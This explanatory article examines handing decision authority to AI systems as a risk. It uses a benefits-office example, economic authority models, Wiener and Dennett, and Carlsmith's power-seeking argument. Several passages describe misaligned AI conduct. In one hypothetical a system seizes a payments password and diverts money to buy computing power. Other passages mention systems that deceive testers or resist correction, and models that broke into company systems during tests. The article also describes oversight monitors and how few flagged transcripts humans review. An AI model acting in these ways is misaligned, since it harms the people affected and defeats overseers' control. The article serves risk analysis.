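# Delegation of decision authority to AI systems as a source of risk

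## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving software the power to make, or in practice determine, a decision that a person would otherwise make. Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a case. The person or body for whom the system decides, such as a ministry or a bank, is the principal. A law or contract can give a system decision authority. A system can also gain it informally, when the people in charge come to rely on its output.

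Writers on AI risk study delegation because it could lead to serious harm that nobody intends. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set aside machine hostility and argue that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what it is allowed to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. They caution that delegation alone does not show that people have lost control, since they may keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Whether a handover costs people control therefore depends largely on what they give up at each stage.

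### A benefits office in three steps

Imagine a public office that pays housing support. Its officers read each claim, decide it, and answer for the decision if the claimant appeals.

The office first buys a system that ranks incoming claims by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud. Officers still decide every claim, but the office has let the system direct their attention. The ranking now determines which files get an hour and which get two minutes, and officers are already suspicious of a claim at the top of the list when they open it.

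A year later the system attaches a proposed decision to every claim, and officers approve the proposals in batches of two hundred. An officer can open any file and change the result, but she rarely does because the batches are meant to save her the reading. Although the law still names her as the person who decides, in practice she has only a veto over the cases she happens to notice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, can make her less likely to use even that veto.

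Finally, the office lets the system pay or refuse by itself. The system is now an AI agent, meaning one that takes actions itself, such as running code or sending payments, instead of only producing text for a person to use. Refusal letters go out without a human decision. Officers hear appeals, check a monthly sample, and can still change the rules or switch the system off.

For a claimant whose file went through unread in a batch of two hundred, the system had been making the decisions for some time before this last step. A newspaper would date the handover from the last step because that was when the legal position changed.

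### Formal and real authority

In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back when the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too badly. The subordinate then has real authority, because the boss approves whatever the subordinate decides.

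Their model has a principal and an agent (here in the economists' sense of someone who acts for another) who must pick one project from several. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth. The principal studies them and learns their worth with probability E; the agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite, which brings her B. If she fails and the agent succeeds, she approves the agent's favourite, which brings her αB on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's choices serve her. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, she can expect

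E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term covers the cases where the agent holds real authority, which occur with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose, for illustration, that in the benefits office's second year an officer fully understands one file in ten, and the system produces an informed proposal for 95 files in a hundred. The system then settles about 85 per cent of the claims, although the officer signs all of them.

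The principal studies the projects until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, so (1 − αe)·B = g′(E). The left side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and more trustworthy. Becoming informed is worth half of B to her when αe is 0.5, but only a tenth when αe is 0.9. A principal therefore rationally checks a good agent less than a bad one, and real authority shifts to the agent even if nobody is lazy or careless. Aghion and Tirole show that overload has a similar effect by raising the cost of the principal's effort, and they name urgency and the presence of several superiors as further causes.

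The model only partly fits the office. Its agent is a person with private interests who takes more initiative when the boss interferes less, so delegation brings a gain as well as a loss of control. A ranking program does not slacken when officers overrule it. The more serious mismatch concerns α, the degree to which the agent's interests match the principal's. The principal in the model knows α, which makes it sensible for her to rubber-stamp the agent's proposals. An office that cannot see how its system reaches a proposal has to estimate α from past cases, and that estimate is a weak guide to cases unlike them.

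An uninformed principal can still guard against harmful decisions, however. Aghion and Tirole note that she can withhold her approval until the agent discloses verifiable information that rules out the harmful options. An officer who cannot judge two hundred files, for example, could demand proof that approving them would not cut off any household with an infant.

They also describe contingent delegation, an arrangement close to the office's final step. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can evaluate the result afterwards and reverse it at a cost. She does so only when her loss from letting it stand is larger than that cost. In a benefits office, this rule counts the office's loss but not the claimant's. Reopening a wrongly refused claim for a small monthly amount may cost the office more than it would gain, in which case the refusal stands however much the claimant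 loses.

Control over information includes control over the choices on offer. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, if the screen offers an officer only "refuse" and "ask for more documents", she decides without considering "pay".

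Park also considers the vendor of the AI model, a party the benefits office may have forgotten about. Before selling a model, the vendor puts it through alignment training, which tunes it towards values the vendor has chosen, such as safety and honesty. The office can reword its instructions and redesign its workflow, but it cannot undo that training, so it delegates to a system whose limits the vendor has set. Park calls this stacked delegation. In the formal version, the training caps how far a system's recommendations can move from their usual pattern, and Park computes the smallest movement that would flip a recommendation. For a system that favours one option in 90 per cent of neutrally worded runs, the threshold is 0.51 nats, a unit of information. At 99 per cent it is 1.61 nats, about three times as much.

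Park then tested four models on 20 scenarios with two options each, and changed the circumstances to see whether the models would switch. Two of the models were Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, so comparing them isolates the effect of that training. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation. The evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models is indirect, since outsiders can observe their rigidity but not its cause. Buyers also want some rigidity, because the limits that block legitimate requests also block harmful ones.

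### Authority, capability and access

Capability is what a system can do if someone uses it. Technical access is what its accounts, tools and connections let it reach. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions of risk. Decision authority needs separate treatment too, because a system can have or lack it at any level of capability or access.

Authority to make a decision is distinct from capability and access. The model behind the office's ranking might be able to decide claims better than any officer and still have no authority to decide one. A maintenance script may have the password to the payments database without having authority to pay anybody. The ranking has no access to payments, but it still determines who waits. Testing measures capability and withdrawing a password limits access, but neither changes the authority that the ranking gained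 when officers stopped reading the files at the bottom of the list.

### What "poorly understood" can mean

A system is opaque when people cannot reliably find out or predict its reasons for a decision. The common complaint that nobody really understands an AI system can refer to three kinds of ignorance, and one can occur without the others.

People may not know how an AI system works internally. A large neural network computes with billions of numbers that were set by training rather than chosen by programmers. Engineers can print every number and still be unable to say what procedure the numbers implement.

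People may not know the reasons for a particular decision. Suppose a claimant loses her housing support and wants to know whether the cause was a gap in her rent record or her postcode. The office may be unable to tell her if nobody kept the data used for that decision, even if its software is a short published formula.

People may also be unable to predict what the system will do outside the conditions in which they tested it. The office has run its system on ten years of old claims and knows how it treats them. It may not know how the system will treat new claims after parliament changes the legal definition of a household, or when a factory closes and thousands of people with odd pay histories apply in the same week. A rulebook of ten thousand legible rules can also produce unexpected results when two of the rules apply to a kind of family that its drafters never imagined.

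Better records would help the claimant with the rent gap but would not address the closed factory. Testing the system on simulated mass redundancies might help with the factory, though the claimant would still know no more than before. Someone who says that an office should not delegate to a system it does not understand could be referring to either problem, so it is worth asking which one they mean.

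Delegating decisions to an AI system can do great damage without misuse or misalignment, for example if a claims office's system misreads a new form and nobody reads the files any more. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when an official has the system refuse claims from a district because of how it votes. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act on goals that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. It need not involve hostility. For example, a system that learned to close cases quickly might refuse the complicated ones.

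### How much people hand over now

The best-known measure of what AI systems could take on comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. A 50 per cent horizon of ten hours means that the agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models'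 abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

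Most of these are software tasks, which are not much like a hardship claim. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon measures what AI systems can do, not how much work organisations hand over to them, and the two can differ widely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates involve a conversion from another capability index, so the ratios are rough, but only a very large error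 could account for the whole gap.

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the share prospectus of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the prospectus, Claude accounted for over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line, and the average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who reviews 45 times as much code as before is in a similar position to the officer with her batch of two hundred. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of this code that goes into use without human changes. That share would be a better measure of delegated authority than the 90 per cent figure.

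Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work AI performs and how well people oversee it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports that by August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading roughly means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and models carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. Anthropic therefore delegated part of the measurement to Claude as well, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with some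 care.

People see very little of this activity, according to oversight figures in the same report. Claude agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers receive the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged. That may be enough if the monitor ranks the right transcripts highest. But like the benefits officers in their first year, the reviewers work from a ranked list, and it is hard for them to tell from the 50 transcripts they receive whether the ranking is right.

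## Who first said the danger lies in authority rather than malice?

In 1950, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), raised the worry that reviewers cannot keep up with a machine. He set it out more precisely in 1960. Samuel Butler had already imagined machines conquering mankind in his novel *Erewhon*, but Wiener was probably the first person with a working knowledge of computers to explain how people could be harmed by obeying machines that had no desires.

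### The governing machine

Wiener was partly answering Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed his book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather information on markets and public opinion, predict what was likely to happen, and make the state the best-informed player in every game its citizens played. He thought such a state could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls Dubarle's idea a dystopia at the birth of computing.

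Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a group of people would use it to control the rest, or that politicians would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had invented them. Using a machine to dominate other people would now be called misuse, so the book does not cleanly separate authority from malice.

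A few pages later, Wiener turns to delegation and contrasts know-how, the ability to achieve a purpose, with "know-what", the ability to settle what the purpose should be. His example of someone with only know-how is an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared only about the mechanism, not the music. He thought such people would accept a machine's decisions for their skill, without asking what principles lay behind them.

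A machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally. Wiener compares it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death at work. People should let such a machine decide what they do only if they have examined the rules it follows and find its principles acceptable.

Examining a learning machine before it is used gives less assurance, because the machine will change. Wiener distinguishes constraints, which designers fix permanently, from preferences, which learning can alter. If the designers of a chess machine do not build in the rules as constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else. A learning machine may make decisions that its owners would not have made and would not accept.

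Wiener extends the warning to armies, corporations and government bureaus, which he calls machines of flesh and blood. People who entrust a decision to one of these will also get a bad answer if they ask a bad question. In a later article, he identifies speed as what computers add to this danger.

### Why speed matters

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) allows that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argues that understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to do its work, in which case their criticism would come too late to prevent damage.

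An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

His plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day, a six-month delay wastes about 1.8 million. If the machine runs twice as fast and he notices no sooner, he wastes twice as many. At the original speed, an owner who gave the same bad instruction but counted his stock every week would waste at most 70,000.

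The operator's position is worse when the machine can learn. Wiener describes checkers programs that studied past games and changed the weight they gave to factors such as mobility and the value of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He concludes that such techniques leave designers and operators without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches many of its decisions.

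He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

Wiener concludes that if people use a machine so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere in time, they had better make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how strongly the article overlaps with later discussions of AI risk. The words about purpose anticipate the problem of misalignment, but the condition before them concerns delegation. If people keep the ability to interfere, they can tolerate some error in the purpose.

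The article also compares the machine to a slave whose master wants him to be intelligent and obedient. Wiener thought nobody could be completely both, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master's actions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Roman had formal authority and the Greek had real authority.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated 1963), Wiener suggests that some people hand dangerous decisions to machines to escape responsibility for them. They can shift the responsibility onto a machine that they "cannot fully understand" but presume to be objective. He compares this to mixing some blank cartridges with the live ones given to a firing squad, so that each soldier can believe he did not fire a fatal shot. On this account, an official may find an opaque system more attractive because it is hard to blame her for a decision she could not have worked out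 herself.

The same book warns against relying on fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because engineers can design them only for dangers they already recognize. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding because he knows that pumps can explode.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program Wiener used as an example of machine learning, replied to him in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic, or believe that the human will is an illusion.

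Samuel had some reason to complain. Wiener had written that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer, and his article referred often to genies and enchanted brooms. Samuel's reply is convincing against the fear that a machine of 1960 might develop ambitions of its own.

However, it does not answer the bottle factory example. The factory has no will, and its owner goes bankrupt because it carries out exactly the purpose he gave it.

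Wiener had discussed and rejected this slogan in his article. He thought it led people to assume that they could always interfere with a machine they had made. That does not follow even if the slogan is true, because a programmer may write every rule by which a checkers program learns and still be unable to foresee the moves that beat him. To answer Wiener, Samuel needed to show that people could find out what a fast machine was doing in time to stop it, which does not depend on whose intentions the machine carries out.

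Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about machine will than their exchange suggests. In comments written for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) quotes an earlier paper in which Wiener said that the dangers of machines were "not those of an independent will" but of human stupidity in material form. Samuel says this conclusion is still valid, but he calls Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and says the fears had proved largely unjustified.

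That objection is better than the one about will because it appeals to what had happened in the meantime, but the evidence was weak. By Samuel's own account, computers had mostly been used to store and process information, and the automatic factory was not yet fully realised. Few machines had held the kind of fast, irrevocable authority Wiener warned about.

Samuel also wanted more delegation, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he describes the field as an attempt to deal with problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". He was right to insist that people remain responsible for what their machines do, and Wiener agreed. Samuel's claim that the programmer specifies a machine's intentions fits current AI systems less well, since their behaviour comes largely from training.

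### Decisions a computer should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to delegating some tasks to computers even when computers could do them. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book, published that year, as being about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only people ought to do.

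*Computer Power and Human Reason* rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a form of calculation that people can ultimately program, while choosing depends on judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he thought computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

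In the benefits office, an officer decides, in this sense, when checking whether a household's income is below the limit, and chooses when excusing a claimant who missed a deadline because her father was dying. A system trained on thousands of such cases might predict the officer's answer almost every time, but Weizenbaum would still refuse to give it the decision, so evidence of its accuracy cannot refute his position.

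His position depends on the prediction that computers will always lack wisdom, which could turn out to be false. He could instead say that claimants are owed a human judgement however good the machine is, but then he would have to explain why an exhausted officer approving files in batches of two hundred provides one. Modern proposals to reserve certain decisions for people face the same difficulty.

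Weizenbaum more broadly criticised what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of treating moral questions as technical ones. A University of St Andrews lecture slide about his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but felt that a moral objection was not enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. The example does not depend on a computer making the decision. Like Wiener's bureaus and armies, the scientists had pursued an effective means without keeping its purpose in mind.

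### Clueless machines

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) compared the idea of a superintelligent AI taking over the world to an urban legend. He thought it distracted people from the more pressing danger of handing control of civilisation to "artificial agents that can't think".

They would do so gradually, because each step makes sense. It would be foolish to do long sums by hand when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, or to find one's way without satellite navigation. Dennett argues that if a system such as IBM's Watson turns out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors will have a moral obligation to use it, and a doctor who defies it will risk a malpractice suit. The doctor would still sign the treatment plan but would have a strong reason not to change it.

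Dennett holds that competence does not require comprehension, so a machine could diagnose disease better than any doctor without understanding what it is doing. In NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, the philosopher Alva Noë explains that Dennett credits this idea to both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produces what looks like design without understanding anything, and a computer can solve a precisely stated problem in the same way.

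A system like this may do excellent work on the cases it was built for but give no warning when given a different kind of case, and its users may not notice the difference. Dennett says that people have overestimated how much computers understand ever since ELIZA, Weizenbaum's early conversation program, and are therefore tempted to ask too much of them. He concludes that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

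Noë thinks the fear of dependence is realistic but points out that people have always depended on their tools. Those tools may now be more closely connected than before. A network failure could conceivably delete every library at once, while the fire at Alexandria destroyed only one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, made a similar case in his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He argued that AI could do serious harm long before it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people across most intellectual work. He was worried about mediocre, unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have wide access to other software. Some of the harms he had in mind, such as terrorism, involve malicious users, but an unreliable system with access to a payments database could do harm without one.

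### Too incompetent to trust, or too competent to follow

Dennett and Marcus argue that machines are not good enough for the authority people give them. Wiener argued in a 1960 article that machines can be so fast and effective that people cannot follow what they are doing. Both arguments imply that people should limit what they hand over, and neither depends on the machines being hostile. Weizenbaum reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds that apply whether or not the machine performs well.

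They disagree about whether a better machine would help. Improving the system reduces the danger if the trouble is incompetence, but may increase it if the trouble is that people cannot follow the system, because they will find its work harder to check and have less reason to try.

To see how this could happen, suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers catch 90 of the errors, so ten get through. A better system makes only 20 errors, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch just two, so 18 get through and the better system does more harm.

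This result depends on the figures. If the new system made only five errors, it would do less harm than the old one even with no reviewers. The competence argument holds only if checking declines faster than errors do, or if the remaining errors are much more serious. Wiener's examples mostly involve serious errors, such as a war machine that could do grave harm by being wrong about the purpose just once.

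The incompetence argument needs revising now that AI systems prove major open conjectures. Whether or not they comprehend anything in Dennett's sense, "basically clueless" no longer usefully describes what they can do. But their reliability is uneven, as their weaker results on METR's judgement tasks showed.

Wiener had noticed the same unevenness in the checkers programs. They could beat their own programmers but were clumsy at finishing games they were winning, because most of them used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

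Success in mathematics is also a poor guide to how well a system will handle a hardship claim. Other mathematicians, or a proof-checking program, can check a proof line by line, so nobody has to accept a theorem on the system's authority. A benefits office has no comparable way to check whether excusing a missed deadline was right.

Dennett's warning about authority that exceeds competence still applies, even to very capable systems. It may be harder to act on than it was in 2015. People soon learn not to rely on a machine that is bad at everything, but officials at a benefits office can much more easily excuse not reading the files when their system can prove a famous theorem.

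## How does risk from delegation differ from risk from malicious aims?

In Wiener's bottle factory, neither the people nor the machinery intended to harm the owner. Talk of malicious aims in AI may refer to either of two things. A person may intend harm and use the system to cause it, which is misuse, or the system itself may supposedly be hostile, like the film computer that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. But as Sienicki and Sienicki explain, a system that selects whatever actions help it complete a task can select harmful ones without anything resembling hatred.

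A misaligned AI system can harm people even if nobody misuses it and it isn't hostile to them. Its goal may have nothing to do with people, who are harmed as a side effect or as a means to that goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example of a side effect, in which an AI system runs an electrical grid that should supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows harm as a means. In the story, a future system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person within weeks, because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

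"Goal" is used in a broad sense here. Carlsmith counts a system as pursuing an objective if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly. The Go program AlphaGo meets this definition, though nobody thinks it is malicious.

Some unintended harm does not come from an AI system's goals. If a trading system tries to make money, as its owner wants, and loses it by misjudging a share price, Carlsmith calls the result unintended but not misaligned. He admits he has no rigorous way to tell faulty objectives from other faults. In the benefits office, the same refusal letters could come from a system that has the right goal but a false belief about people with odd pay histories, or from one that has learned a goal that leaves those people out.

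### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith's 2021 report makes the best-known careful argument that misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it. Some premises depend on the systems' goals, and others depend on what people decide to do with the systems.

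| Premise | Does it concern goals? | Does it concern what people choose to deploy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | No | No, only capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | No | Yes |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Yes | Partly, through "attractive to deploy" |
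| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage of over $1 trillion in total. | Yes | Yes, because people have deployed them |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. | Partly, because the systems resist correction | Partly, through how much influence they already have |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. | No | No, it is a judgement of value |

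In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent. He gave the first premise 65 per cent, which implies a probability of about 8 per cent that the other five all hold if such systems become possible. By May 2022 he had raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent. He describes these numbers as subjective and unstable, and the structure of the argument is more useful than the overall figure.

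Most of the premises that mention goals also mention deployment. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed when it moves from the laboratory into a position of real influence, even if it exerts that influence through people who follow its instructions. By this standard, the benefits office deployed its system in the first year, when the system only ranked the files. He adds that deployment is often gradual, since people may make many separate decisions that each give a system slightly more influence.

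Carlsmith thinks people might deploy a system that will seek power partly because they do not know it will. He does not expect them to intentionally deploy a system that obviously behaves too badly to be useful. He worries about systems that do well in tests, perhaps because they behave well in every situation the testers thought of, or because they deceive the testers. He also thinks that some people may know or strongly suspect that a system is dangerous and deploy it anyway because it offers them something they badly want.

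He compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are smarter than people and will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. Scientists keep them confined at first. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country starts using its own chimpanzees, and it becomes very hard to refuse them a larger role.

Whoever deploys the system gets most of the benefit but bears only part of the risk. The risk also grows with the number of organisations. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 98 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all 50 are careful enough is 36 per cent.

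Much of the argument is therefore about delegation. Incentives and competition explain how an AI system came to be running something important, and its goals explain why it might then take more power than people gave it.

### How bad would the goals have to be?

The premises about goals rest on an idea called instrumental convergence. Power, in the broad sense of resources, freedom of action and continued operation, helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek it.

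Thorstad objects that this idea merges three claims of very different strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first is easy to accept, but the second is harder to show and the third harder still, and Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the third. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

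Similarly, a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system must either give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people or give so much weight to something else that it outweighs that harm. Thorstad accepts that training often instils the wrong goal. For example, one game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he replies that such agents were very simple, and that no known case comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require. He also argues that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking don't establish that misalignment would lead to catastrophe.

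His own evidence about language models is thin. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused for sensible moral reasons, which shows that it could recognise an atrocity when someone described one. The refusal is much weaker evidence of what a model will do forty steps into a task, when no one has pointed out the moral question.

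The logical point is stronger, and Carlsmith has since moved towards it. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he writes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague, and that finding some incentive for a system to seek power is not enough. One has to compare that incentive with everything else the system cares about and with its other options.

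If Thorstad is right, premises 3 to 5 become much less likely, while premise 2 is unaffected. Organisations would still have strong reasons to hand decisions to systems they cannot check, and those systems could still be wrong. But power-seeking would no longer explain how the harm grows so large. The scale of the harm would instead depend on how much authority people have handed over and whether they can still reverse its effects.

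### Two tests

Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for what the defendant did. The same question can separate aims from authority:

- **Aims.** Leave the system's authority as it is, but give better aims to the person using it or to the system itself. Does the harm still occur?
- **Authority.** Leave the aims as they are, but take back some of the system's power to decide. Does the harm still occur?

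If the answer is no, whatever changed was a cause of the harm. Four versions of the benefits office give different results.

In the first case, a fraudster uses a chatbot to forge tenancy agreements and then claims support for flats that do not exist. An honest person would not have done this. The chatbot decides nothing, so there is no decision authority to take back. Cutting off the fraudster's account might help, but only by limiting access to a tool.

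In the second case, the office lets its system only rank claims. The system obtains the password to the payments database and starts moving money to buy itself more computing power. It would not have done this with better aims, but the office cannot prevent the theft by withholding authority over payments, because it never granted any. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for a similar case, in which a system breaks out of its training environment.

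In the third example, the system has learned to close cases quickly and the office lets it refuse claims by itself, so it refuses the complicated ones. A system that aimed at correct decisions would not refuse claims for being complicated, and an officer who read each refusal before it went out would catch most of these.

In the fourth case, the system aims to make correct decisions but misreads a new form. It already has the aims the office wants, so improving them would not prevent the mistake. An officer reading the form herself would have noticed it.

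| Case | Does the harm still occur with better aims? | Does it still occur with less authority? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a tool | No | Yes | The person's aims |
| A system seizes power nobody gave it | No | Yes | The system's aims |
| A misaligned system has power that people gave it | No | No | Aims and authority together |
| A well-meant system is wrong | Yes | No | Authority |

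In the third case, changing either the system's aims or its authority prevents the harm, so the two are joint causes. Suppose that one system in ten has learned to close cases quickly, and that half of all offices let their systems refuse claims unread. If the two are independent, 5 per cent of offices have the problem, and halving either figure reduces that to 2.5 per cent. Because the two figures are multiplied together, the original 5 per cent cannot be divided into a share due to aims and a share due to authority.

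Misuse can also have joint causes. An official who wants to refuse every claim from a district that votes against his party would once have needed his officers to do it, and some of them might have objected or told a journalist. If an AI system decides the claims, he only has to change a setting. Either better aims or less delegation would have prevented the harm. Someone who classifies the case as misuse and considers only the official's aims would overlook the option of delegating less.

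Other cases fall between two rows. In 2026, for instance, AI models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests after a misconfiguration gave them unintended internet access.

The authority test also depends on who would decide instead. If the system wrongly refuses 20 claims in 1,000 and tired officers wrongly refuse 30, returning the decisions to the officers would increase wrongful refusals overall. The system might still refuse a claimant whom an officer would have paid. The test would then correctly identify the system's authority as a cause of her loss, but that would not mean the office should take that authority away.

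The aims test is difficult for a different reason, which is that people can't look up a trained system's aims and have to infer them from its behaviour. A single mistake usually fits more than one explanation, but repeating the task many times provides more evidence.

### Do models fail in a consistent direction?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research fellowship at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly and measured how consistent the models' errors were. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should err in a consistent direction, while an incoherent system's errors should vary from one attempt to the next.

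The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, where every mistake is systematic, to 1, where every mistake is inconsistent.

In the coding tasks, automatic tests check the software that a model writes in each run. Suppose the software passes a particular test in 24 of 30 runs. The average score is 0.8 and the error is 0.2. The squared bias is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the variance is the remaining 0.16. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.16 divided by 0.2, or 0.8. If the software had failed the test in all 30 runs, the error would be pure bias and error-incoherence would be 0. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied a similar split to the probabilities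 that models gave to each answer.

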